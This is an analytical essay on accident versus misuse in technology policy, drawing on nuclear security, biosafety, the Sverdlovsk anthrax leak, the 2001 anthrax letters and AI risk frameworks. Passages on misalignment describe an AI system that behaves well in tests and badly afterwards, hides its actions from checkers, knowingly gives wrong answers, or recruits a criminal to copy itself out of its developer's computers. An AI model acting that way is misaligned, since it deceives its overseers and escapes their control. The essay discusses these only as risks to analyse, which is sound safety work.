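# Accident and Misuse in Technology Policy: What Happens When the Two Risks Are Merged

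## What counts as an accident and what counts as misuse

Governments that regulate dangerous technologies worry about two kinds of harm. An accident is harm that nobody in the causal chain intended, including harm from error, malfunction and carelessness. Misuse is harm that someone intends or knowingly accepts when using the technology. Misuse that aims to cause harm is usually called malicious use. Many technologies carry both risks. A virus can get out of a laboratory through a torn glove or because someone steals it. A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian because it failed to recognise them or because a hacker steered it.

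A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, how, and why. Accidents and misuse have different threat models, but policy often merges the two risks by treating them as one. Merging takes three forms. A shared definition puts accidents and hostile acts under one legal or technical term. A single remedy is a measure designed for one risk but presented by its backers as covering both. With a misread cause, people respond to an accident as if it were an attack, or to an attack as if it were an accident. Whether merging does any harm is an open question, and answering it requires being able to tell the two risks apart.

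### Three questions about intent

Intent separates accident from misuse, but a test of intent has to specify whose intent counts, what that person must have intended to do, and where in the chain of causes the intent must occur.

A technology's designers, its operators, and outsiders who interfere with it can all want different things. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined AI disasters that kill nearly all humans according to whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI system itself. Other definitions consider fewer parties. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), counts as misuse only what a user does against the developer's wishes, which excludes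 a developer who builds a harmful system on purpose. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, includes malicious builders and cites PoisonGPT, a system for spreading misinformation at scale.

People nearly always intend their acts, but not always the consequences. A technician who disables an alarm because it keeps going off does not mean for anyone to die. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies a risk as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. The March 2026 version of the database holds 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, with 35 per cent coded as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional. For the remaining 30 per cent or so, the original framework did not make the intent clear.

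The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal statutes, makes a finer division into purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Someone who acts with purpose wants the harm, and someone who acts with knowledge is practically certain it will follow. Both belong under misuse. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person should have known of it. The harm they cause is an accident by the definition above, though they may be very much to blame. Most disputes over the word "accident" are about recklessness and negligence.

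Long causal chains also mix intended and unintended steps. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, rival states write their "red lines" into autonomous drone fleets. A minor border violation triggers an automatic counterattack, the counterattack crosses a deeper line, and the escalation kills almost everyone. Although no leader wanted this outcome, Critch and Tsimerman classify it as intentional because they follow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, which treats the deaths of bystanders killed in a murder as murder too. An engineer might see a control system with a dangerous feedback loop and call the deaths an accident.

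### Misuse without malice

The word "misuse" in product-safety law can badly mislead a reader who comes from security policy. In product-safety law, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means wrong use that a manufacturer can predict. The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006, for instance, applies the phrase to use that goes against the instructions but may result from predictable human behaviour. A worker might reach past a guard to clear a jam, or stand on the top step of a ladder, without wanting to hurt anyone. The manufacturer has to design with both cases in mind. The EU's AI Act has adopted the phrase.

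Some writers on AI also use the word this way. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* lists users who "unknowingly misuse" a system among the sources of unintentional harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe misuse that arises in ordinary, non-hostile use, such as when a patient relies on wrong medical advice from a chatbot whose training data had gaps. Such harm is accidental, so a legal duty to guard against "misuse", read in the product-safety sense, may be largely a duty to prevent accidents. It can appear to protect people from criminals while providing little such protection.

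### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against unintended harm and "security" to mean protection against hostile people. Lin and colleagues explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise garbles the text, the receiver computes a different number and detects the error. A forger may do the same damage to the message but, unlike noise, can react to the defence by computing a new checksum for the altered text. To stop the forger, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

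Security and protection against misuse are similar but not identical. Much security work protects the system itself from theft, tampering or intrusion, but a person can also do harm with a system that nobody has broken into. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that in cases of misuse, the AI may work exactly as its designers planned, and the danger comes from the person's purpose.

In the life sciences, biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release of pathogens, and biosecurity means preventing their theft or deliberate misuse. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2022) defines an accident as an "unintended occurrence that could result in harm", a definition that includes near misses. Its glossary also defines an umbrella term, "biorisk", which explicitly covers accidental infection, loss, theft and misuse, while keeping biosafety and biosecurity as separate terms.

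English is one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, found that this often makes it unclear which extreme AI risks a Chinese text is about. Biological terms can also be confused in translation. EU-OSHA's *Biosafety*, an entry in the EU workplace-safety agency's multilingual thesaurus, translates the English "biosafety" as *biosécurité* in French and *bioseguridad* in Spanish, which an English reader would take for "biosecurity". Two delegations can therefore agree on a word but have different risks in mind, even if no one decided to merge them.

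### The last step in the chain

By the late 2010s, discussions of AI commonly divided risks into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described how each category directs policymakers' attention. When policymakers think about misuse, they focus on a malicious person's motives, incentives and access, which leads to proposals such as reviewing AI research before publication to keep dangerous capabilities from the wrong people. When they think about accidents, they focus on an engineer's patience, competence and caution, which leads to work on systems that people can interpret and that do not fail badly in new conditions.

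Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticized the accident and misuse views for stopping at the last causal step, either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Both views assume that the harm would probably not have happened if that person or system had been different. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations this would barely change the level of risk. They compared it to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

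They called their alternative a structural perspective. Structural risk comes from incentives and competition, and changing one person's behaviour would barely lower it. One of their examples is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state that feared losing its weapons would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. The tracking software would have worked as designed, and the war that followed might involve no AI at all.

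An event that looks like a plain accident can also have structural causes. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision software. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Better sensors would not have removed that pressure, and neither would replacing one engineer if the next one faced the same choice.

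*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) has since divided structural risks into those that begin in society, those that begin in AI systems, and feedback loops between the two. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's term "perspective" seems safer, because an accident can also have structural causes, as the Uber crash did.

### Reckless developers

The engineers who disabled the brake did not want anyone to die, but it is hard to believe they never thought of the danger. Krueger (2023) criticizes the distinction over cases like this in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Krueger expected any existential catastrophe ("x-risk") from AI to come from reckless and negligent deployment. Calling that an "accident", Krueger argued, makes it sound unpredictable and absolves the developers. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the result, but Krueger thought almost nobody wants to destroy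 the world, while many people would accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger objected less to the two words than to offering them as the only options, because the catastrophe Krueger considered most likely fits neither.

Commenters on the post defended the distinction. John Wentworth had nearly the opposite impression of the word, since in his experience industrial accidents typically come from obvious risks that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that "structural" is the word that sounds as if nobody did wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents makes more careful developers look like the solution, when incentives push developers to be less careful. Steven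 Byrnes noted that an official commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States assigned plenty of blame.

Byrnes also had a practical reason for keeping the distinction. People new to the subject tend to assume, even after many corrections, that an AI catastrophe must involve someone using AI to do evil. Without a separate word for accidents, people stop discussing them. A commenter called zeshen argued that different kinds of harm need different remedies, using guns as an example. Mistaking a real gun for a prop calls for better safety protocols, a school shooting calls for laws and security, and a war calls for better international relations.

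Rob Bensinger wanted to keep both categories and offered a rule for mixed cases. If someone uses AI to try to become a dictator and loses control of the system, Bensinger would call it an accident, because the would-be dictator's aims no longer affect what happens. Under Critch and Tsimerman's rule of transferred intent, the same case could well count as misuse if the plan involved killing. Byrnes thought that a war in which AI systems on both sides wipe out humanity in the crossfire was neither accident nor misuse, and agreed with Krueger that the two categories do not cover everything.

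Krueger is right about the missing middle. Judging by the thread, though, much of the dispute was about what the word "accident" connotes, which is easy to fix. Calling a harm an accident should mean only that nobody intended it, and leave open who was at fault. Krueger's point about remedies is harder to answer. If the developer knowingly took the risk because competitors were doing the same, neither a safety manual nor a background check on users would have prevented the harm.

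### Four hard cases

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours without it. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, gave PBS Frontline a similar account of a forgotten filter. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports at least 66 deaths, with human cases up to 4 kilometres away and animal cases up to 50 kilometres away. Soviet authorities blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

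Nobody intended the release, so it was an accident. But the plant was producing spores for a covert weapons programme, which Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* describes as a direct violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. According to Chas Bartolome (2022), the outbreak was the first incident to make outsiders suspect the programme. In March 1980 the United States confronted the Soviet Union over the treaty.

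Sverdlovsk is no longer a puzzling case once the intent behind the programme and the intent behind the event are recorded separately. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) does this in a table of 71 incidents, where Sverdlovsk has the programme type "Bioweapon" and the event type "Accident". The two entries also point to different remedies. An alarm on the exhaust vent might have saved the victims by making the plant safer, but the plant would still have been producing illegal weapons.

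Careless insiders are also hard to classify because, from outside, carelessness and theft can look alike. Staff who handle pathogens have the access a thief would want. Manheim and Lewis list a fatal needlestick with Ebola virus at the Russian laboratory VECTOR in 2004, and a West Nile virus shipment that exposed 50 Federal Express workers in Ohio in 2003. They also note that access to laboratory samples made the American anthrax attacks of 2001 possible. Sometimes it is unclear from the record whether an insider was careless or stealing. Their table has a 2004 entry for three mice exposed to plague at a university in New Jersey, with the event type given only as "Missing Specimens". Investigators should keep both possibilities open until someone finds out what happened.

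An enemy's deception can also cause an accident. Suppose an enemy army puts out decoys to protect its tanks, and they lead an autonomous weapon to attack a bus it mistakes for a tank. This is an unintended engagement, the term for a weapon's use of force against people or objects its commanders or operators did not mean to target. The enemy intended the deception but not the deaths on the bus, so the harm is an accident. If the enemy had steered the weapon towards the bus on purpose, the same deaths would result from misuse. The Pentagon's definition of "failure" in autonomous weapons includes both enemy action and malfunction. Lin and colleagues describe a similar overlap in civilian life, where an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and causes a crash, so that a security breach produces a safety failure.

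The last case is a misaligned AI system, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. A loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its developers or operators intended, in a way they cannot readily correct. To the developer this is an accident. But a capable misaligned system could behave well during tests and badly afterwards, or hide its actions from the people checking it, which would make it more like the forger than like noise on the line. Ordinary reliability testing would be a poor defence, whether or not a machine can really "intend" anything, because it assumes that the system does not hide its faults.

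A misaligned system and a malicious user are different problems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AGI that does what people want could also do what malicious people want. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Where this tradeoff holds, reducing the risk of accidents from misalignment increases the risk of misuse, and a single score for "AI risk" would hide the tradeoff.

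### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues put risks from misaligned systems in a separate category. They group risks by the measures that would reduce them, so they ask which actor, if any, has bad intent.

| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately causes harm with the system, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure |
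| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | The system gives convincing answers that it "knows" are wrong |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm in a short series of outputs without knowing it | The real world is complex | An AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture | AI gradually takes over political and economic responsibilities |

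The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for a system to "know" something. Shah and colleagues say that a system knows a reason for its output if that reason is present in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. A joke about death told to a user at a funeral is a mistake, because nobody had told the system about the funeral. A loan-scoring program that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned, because the bias is in the program. This definition makes misalignment a very wide category, and "the AI is an adversary" is an odd way to describe some of the cases it covers.

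They add that the four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would combine misalignment and misuse. Krueger's reckless developer still has no clear place. The definitions of misuse, misalignment and mistakes mention the developer only as the person whose intentions someone or something else has violated. A company that cut corners to beat a rival would fall under structural risks, if it fit anywhere.

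The paper then concentrates on misuse and misalignment and sets aside structural risks and mistakes. It argues that structural risks mostly need new norms and institutions that a developer cannot supply. For mistakes, it argues that where people already have to defend against adversaries, the same defences should also be enough to prevent accidents, and that elsewhere ordinary safety engineering should be enough. It allows two exceptions in which a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. An AI might invent a dangerous technology without realising it, and military competition may lead to deployment despite the risks. Relying on defences against adversaries to prevent mistakes is a single remedy in the sense defined above, and it sometimes works. For example, a keyed code that detects forged messages also detects transmission errors, but a login check that keeps hackers out of a power grid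 won't stop an authorised agent from overloading it by mistake.

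## Which measures each kind of risk calls for

Most measures against misuse keep dangerous things away from anyone who might want to do harm, or give that person a reason to hold back. Most measures against accidents change equipment and routines to make errors rarer or stop them from spreading. A few measures lower both risks, and some lower one while raising the other.

### Measures against misuse

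Vetting keeps some dangerous people out of sensitive jobs. Employers check a candidate's record before granting access and watch for signs of trouble afterwards. An honest person with a clean record can still drop a flask, so vetting does little to prevent accidents. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), two of the agency's advisory groups agree that safety also depends on reliable staff, but note that security checks typically go further.

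Vetting has limits even against misuse. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, point out that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests. Background checks also can't predict what an honest person will do when their family is threatened. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery in Northern Ireland in which thieves kidnapped the families of two bank managers to make them open the vault.

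Access limits give fewer people the opportunity to do harm. A lock or badge reader keeps most people out, and a two-person rule means a thief needs an accomplice. Access limits also prevent some accidents by keeping untrained people away from hazards. The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* lists them under both biosafety and biosecurity. However, an IAEA presentation warns that barriers meant to delay intruders can also slow an emergency crew or staff trying to escape.

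Secrecy hides information an attacker would need, such as the location of a stockpile or the steps for making a weapon. Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or know-how abroad, so hostile buyers need more time and money to get them. Neither measure makes accidents less likely in a licensed laboratory, though export controls may limit how many places have the equipment.

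Deterrence means threatening people with punishment or retaliation so that they decide against doing harm. Nobody decides to make a mistake, so deterrence has little effect on pure error. It has more effect on recklessness, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to spend money preventing one.

Attackers can study these measures and adapt. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that attackers may think of a strategy that the designers did not, so security planners often use "red teams", people who play attackers, to look for weaknesses. According to Bunn and Sagan, many people in nuclear security have a background in engineering and nuclear safety, which can lead them to assume that a system is secure once it blocks the routes its designers identified. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of tamper-evident seal. Testers defeated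 all of them without detection, in about five minutes on average, using materials from a hardware store.

### Measures against accidents

Testing exposes faults before they hurt anyone. Engineers run a system under the conditions it is likely to face and repair what breaks. This works well for faults that occur whether or not anyone is watching, but less well against an attacker, who looks for conditions that nobody tested.

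Containment limits the damage after an error. A sealed cabinet or a filtered exhaust keeps a spilled pathogen away from the public, but it won't stop an employee from stealing a vial. Some containment also works against attackers. The thick structure around a nuclear reactor holds in radioactive material after an accident and protects the reactor from an assault.

Redundancy provides a spare in case a part fails. If two pumps each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But a flood or a saboteur could disable both at once, which makes the true chance much higher. The IAEA's advisers therefore list redundancy together with diversity and physical separation as important for both safety and security. A single accident or attack is less likely to disable both pumps if they have different designs and are in different rooms.

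Training makes errors less frequent and helps staff respond when one occurs. It does not make a hostile employee less hostile, and it may make them more capable of causing harm.

The last two measures help people learn from mistakes. Blame-free reporting lets staff report errors and near misses without being punished, so managers hear about a weak point before it causes serious harm. An open investigation makes the cause of an accident public, so other sites can check whether they have the same problem.

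### Measures that lower both risks

Reducing the number of dangerous items lowers the risks of both accident and misuse, because a vial that does not exist cannot leak or be stolen. It also does not require anyone to guess other people's intentions. Closing sites has a similar effect if the work stops. If the work moves to the remaining sites, each of them may become more accident-prone, and a thief will find more in one place.

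Shutdown mechanisms stop a dangerous process whether a fault or a person started it. They have to resist tampering, since an attacker might disable the switch or use it to cause an outage. Recovery plans also work for either cause. A hospital treats an infected patient the same way after a spill as after an attack, and a company restores its files from the same backups in either case. After an attack, responders also have to preserve evidence and prepare for a second strike.

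Safety and security staff can also share their analysis. At a nuclear plant, safety engineers work out which equipment could release radioactivity if it failed. The security team can then identify what a saboteur would target and protect it with an extra layer of detection and access control. The IAEA's advisers call this a particularly useful example of the two fields working together.

### Secrecy and shared lessons

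The first of three conflicts between the measures concerns information. Openness helps other sites avoid an accident but can also help an attacker. Lin and colleagues note that making an AI model more transparent helps developers debug it but might reveal weaknesses that attackers could exploit. According to UNC, a laboratory's biohazard sign normally names the pathogen, the precautions to take and the investigator to contact. Cleaners need that information, but it would also be useful to a thief. UNC tells its laboratories to look for solutions that meet both safety and security needs. Where no law requires a biosecurity programme, UNC gives priority to the health of staff and the surrounding environment.

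Secrecy can also weaken security. Bunn and Sagan (2014) found that nuclear operators routinely shared safety incidents and lessons through international organisations, but that "nothing comparable" existed for nuclear security. Security managers therefore had little chance to learn from thefts and sabotage elsewhere. Separating the lessons from the sensitive details can help. For example, a laboratory can save lives by warning others that a certain type of glove tears easily, without revealing where it keeps its pathogens.

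### Punishment and honest reporting

Suppose a laboratory cannot find one of its samples. A thief may have taken it, or someone may have written down the wrong number. If every missing sample leads to a criminal investigation, an employee who finds a discrepancy has a reason to correct the inventory quietly, which hides thefts as well as clerical errors. But if the laboratory promises never to punish anyone who reports a loss, a thief can report the stolen sample as lost.

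One compromise is to protect people who promptly report honest errors, but not those who act deliberately or conceal what happened. Someone then has to judge intent, and staff have to trust that person's judgement.

Reporting a colleague is harder still. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Supervisors or co-workers had noticed worrying behaviour by 97 per cent of them before the attack, but their organisations ignored it. Bunn and Sagan blame such failures partly on incentives, because acting can mean a long and unpleasant procedure, and it is often easier to let a difficult employee move to another post.

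### Sagan on added guards

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure. He treated extra guards as a form of redundancy, like spare parts in a machine, and identified three ways they could backfire.

Sagan's first problem is common-mode error, a single fault that brings down the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, explains it using aircraft engines. Adding engines makes a plane less likely to lose all its power, but more likely to be destroyed by a fire in one of them. Likewise, each new guard is another person who might be working for the attackers. The second problem is social shirking, where people make less effort because they expect someone else to act. The third is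 overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take greater risks.

In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards themselves committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. The figure does not include the thefts that other guards prevented, so it is not enough to decide whether a site should hire more guards.

Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. In the model, people notice a security gap and hire guards to close it, but the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed. As the force grows, infiltration becomes easier. Security improves at first, then falls before reaching the target, which leads to more hiring until the budget runs out. The simulation supported Sagan's concerns about common-mode error and shirking. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to a common-mode error.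 The result depends heavily on the fixed capacity for supervision, so it shows how a backfire could happen but provides little evidence of how often one does.

Bunn agreed that guards are not like independent machine parts, and added that rushed hiring can mean weaker background checks and shorter training. But Bunn saw advantages in a larger force. It has enough people for a two-person rule, and one traitor among twenty guards matters less than one among five. Guards who expect to win are also more likely to stay and fight.

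How much extra guards help depends largely on how quickly shirking sets in. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, and the guards succeed or fail independently, then *n* guards with individual effectiveness *e* stop it with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. That probability is 84 per cent with two guards, 56 per cent with five, and zero with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Five guards then stop the attack about 92 per cent of the time, and the decline after that is gradual. With a multiplier of 0.95, the probability soon approaches 100 per cent and stays there.

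Nobody has published data showing which curve is right. Bunn suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. Bunn also pointed out that Sagan had given a warning, not a recommendation against hiring guards.

Backup equipment has a similar drawback as a safeguard against accidents. It gives engineers more parts and connections to understand, and a system that keeps running on its spare can hide the main part's failure.

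### An invented example

In an invented example, a country has 100 laboratories that work with a dangerous pathogen, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of an accidental escape. The laboratories employ 1,000 people, each with a 0.01 per cent chance per year of deliberately releasing the pathogen. The expected number of accidents is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 a year, and the expected number of deliberate releases is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 a year. The total is 0.2 events a year, or one every five years on average.

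| Policy | Accidents per year | Deliberate releases per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Vetting that halves misuse | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Half as many laboratories and staff | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Secrecy that halves misuse but raises accidents by half | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Secrecy does not lower the total number of releases, because the extra accidents cancel out the reduction in misuse. A government that counted only deliberate releases would see them fall by half and judge secrecy to be as effective as vetting, which does lower the total.

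Halving the number of laboratories and staff works best in the table, but the table leaves out the value of the lost research. Its figures also hold only if the remaining laboratories do not take on the work of those that close. If each did twice the work and became twice as likely to have an escape, the accident rate would stay at 0.10.

The ranking also depends on treating every event as equally bad. Suppose a deliberate release does ten times as much harm as an accident, perhaps because the attacker chooses a crowded place. If an accident counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm with no change is 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 units a year. Secrecy lowers it to 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65, so it becomes worthwhile despite the extra accidents. The government needs separate figures for accidents and misuse, and some idea of how severe each would be, to find this out.

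### Three forms of merging

The same laboratories can illustrate the three forms of merging. Under a shared definition, the government might count any release, accidental or deliberate, as a "biological incident" and publish a single total. After the secrecy policy, that total would still be 0.20. Officials could correctly conclude from it that secrecy brought no overall gain, but they couldn't see that accidents had risen, which they would need to know to fix the problem. A shared definition can therefore be useful as long as someone also counts accidental and deliberate releases separately.

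A minister who announced that vetting will protect the public from "releases of dangerous pathogens" would be offering a single remedy for both accidents and misuse. Vetting may be worth doing, but it would leave the expected number of accidents at 0.10 a year, and people who believe the minister may see no need for better filters.

Mistaking an accident for misuse, or misuse for an accident, can do damage. If a pathogen escapes through a worn filter and the police spend months looking for a saboteur, other laboratories may keep using worn filters. If managers record a theft as a counting error, the thief keeps their job and their access.

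### The argument against merging

The case against merging accident and misuse has three premises:

1. Accidents and misuse need different measures.
2. When people debate them as one risk, they choose measures suited to whichever is more vivid.
3. The less vivid risk then gets less protection than it would if people treated the two separately.

If all three are true, merging the two risks leaves people less protected against the less vivid one. Total harm does not necessarily rise, since the more vivid risk may also be the more serious one.

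Some measures help with both accident and misuse, including shutdown mechanisms, recovery plans and keeping fewer dangerous items. UNC says that laboratories with good biosafety programmes already meet many of the basic requirements for securing their materials. But no shared measure can replace a background check or a blame-free reporting system, and the conflict over secrecy would remain even if most other measures overlapped. The claim that the two risks need different measures is therefore only partly true. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that some important measures lower only one risk, and that a few of these raise the other.

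Sagan's article gives some support to the claim about vividness. After a major disaster, officials have to be seen doing something, even when the causes are uncertain, and hiring guards is a simple and visible response. But the way people frame a debate may result from their interests rather than cause the policy. A security agency that wants a larger budget will talk about terrorists, and a company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer to talk about criminals rather than its own mistakes. Separating the two risks on paper would not change what the agency or the company wants. Showing that framing matters would require a case in which policy changed along with the framing while the interests involved stayed much the same.

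If the two risks were treated separately, the less vivid one might get its own budget, or it might get nothing because nobody was worried about it. A laboratory that could never raise money for safety alone may get better locks and inventories from a security programme, and these also prevent some accidents.

Separate agencies also leave gaps. If a hacker takes control of a car and crashes it, a safety regulator may consider the attack outside its remit, while a security agency may concentrate on stolen data. In the nuclear field, the IAEA's advisers found that differences between the safety and security glossaries can hinder cooperation, and recommended a common glossary. They also wanted a more integrated culture, and close coordination wherever a country has two authorities. However, they did not consider merging the IAEA's basic safety and security documents a simple solution, because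 countries would still need the specific elements of a security system.

The most practical objection is that people often have to act before they know the cause. When a sample goes missing or a power grid fails, responders cannot wait to find out whether someone did it on purpose. This is a good reason for response plans that work for both accidents and misuse. Acting early also makes people more likely to misread the cause, because a provisional guess can become policy.

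### Young and Leveson's case for joint analysis

The systems engineers William Young and Nancy Leveson argue that safety and security specialists should analyse a system together. They point out that it may never be possible to determine someone's intent, and that designers have more control over their own system than over its enemies. They would start with the losses the system must prevent. A nuclear plant has to keep radioactivity from escaping, whether the cause is a broken valve or a saboteur.

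STPA-Sec, a method for analyzing security, grew out of a safety technique called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts first list the unacceptable losses and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next they look for dangerous control actions, such as giving a harmful command, failing to give a necessary one, giving it at the wrong time, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Finally, they work out what could cause each dangerous action. STPA-Sec follows the same steps but adds deliberate acts to the possible causes in the last one.

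Friendly fire shows why the shared steps are useful. A missile crew might shoot down a friendly aircraft because a broken data link, or false signals sent by an enemy, led the crew to believe it was hostile. A designer who asks how the crew could make that mistake can find both causes. Traditional methods that look for broken components can miss cases in which every component works as designed but the system still does something dangerous.

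Young and Leveson reported that, in comparisons on safety problems, STPA found the scenarios that older methods found and many more, apparently with less time and effort. They had less evidence for security. The first case studies looked promising, but a formal comparison with red teams was still under way.

The approach is a strong argument against separating safety and security from the start. It is a weaker argument for using a single remedy, because intent matters again in the final step, when analysts look for causes and choose defences. A second data link would protect the missile crew if the first one broke. But if an enemy could send the same false signal over both links, the crew would need a way to check who had sent it.

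## Laboratory rules after the 2001 anthrax letters

The first rules for genetic engineering dealt only with accidents. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some were worried enough to call for a voluntary pause in certain experiments. On 24 February 1975 about 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California to decide whether the work could resume. According to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025), the researchers were terrified of accidentally creating diseases that could infect laboratory staff and the wider community.

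*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that scientists match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and described four levels. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking. The highest required air locks, showers, filtered exhaust and air pressure low enough to keep germs from drifting out. The statement relied most on biological barriers, meaning bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory. It also advised against some experiments altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. None of these measures would stop a scientist who wanted to cause an outbreak, since that person could choose a hardier strain.

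The statement does not mention deliberate misuse. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, explains that the participants did not discuss bioweapons because the recent Biological Weapons Convention had apparently dealt with them. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises Cobb's research, adds that the organisers ruled the subject out because they feared an alarmist overreaction. Meanwhile the Soviet Union had begun a secret weapons programme that involved its delegates at Asilomar.

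Containment rules would not have stopped a government from making weapons, so the organisers had a reasonable case for leaving weapons to a treaty, but the treaty had no inspectors. Keeping the two risks apart let the scientists agree on good accident rules within days, but it did not ensure that anyone else was dealing with misuse.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to media organisations in New York and Florida. The notes inside carried the date of the 11 September attacks and the words "Death to America". The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that five people died and 17 others fell ill. About 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution.

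At first investigators did not know whether they were looking for a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person. They considered more than 1,000 possible suspects, including Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute, whom they later excluded. By 2007 genetic tests had led them to a flask of spores kept at the same institute by Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist. The US Department of Justice concluded that Ivins had sent the letters alone.

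Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The government's conclusion also rests on other evidence, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory before each mailing.

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, while people were still dying of anthrax, and a second law in June 2002. Lawmakers had to decide whom to guard against about six years before investigators identified their main suspect.

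### The select agent programme

Before the 2001 letters, a 1996 US antiterrorism law already required the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins, now called select agents, and to regulate transfers between laboratories. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, the law responded to concern about how easily people could obtain disease-causing agents. The law also required training.

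The PATRIOT Act extended the controls on transferring select agents to cover possessing them as well. Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* explains that the act barred "restricted persons" from select agents, including people with certain criminal records and some foreign nationals. The act also made it a crime to possess any biological agent for an inappropriate reason. US Congress' *Public Law 107–188* (2002) required laboratories to register and created a national database of who held which agents and where. Laboratories now had to keep inventories, and anyone who knowingly held a listed agent without registering could go to prison.

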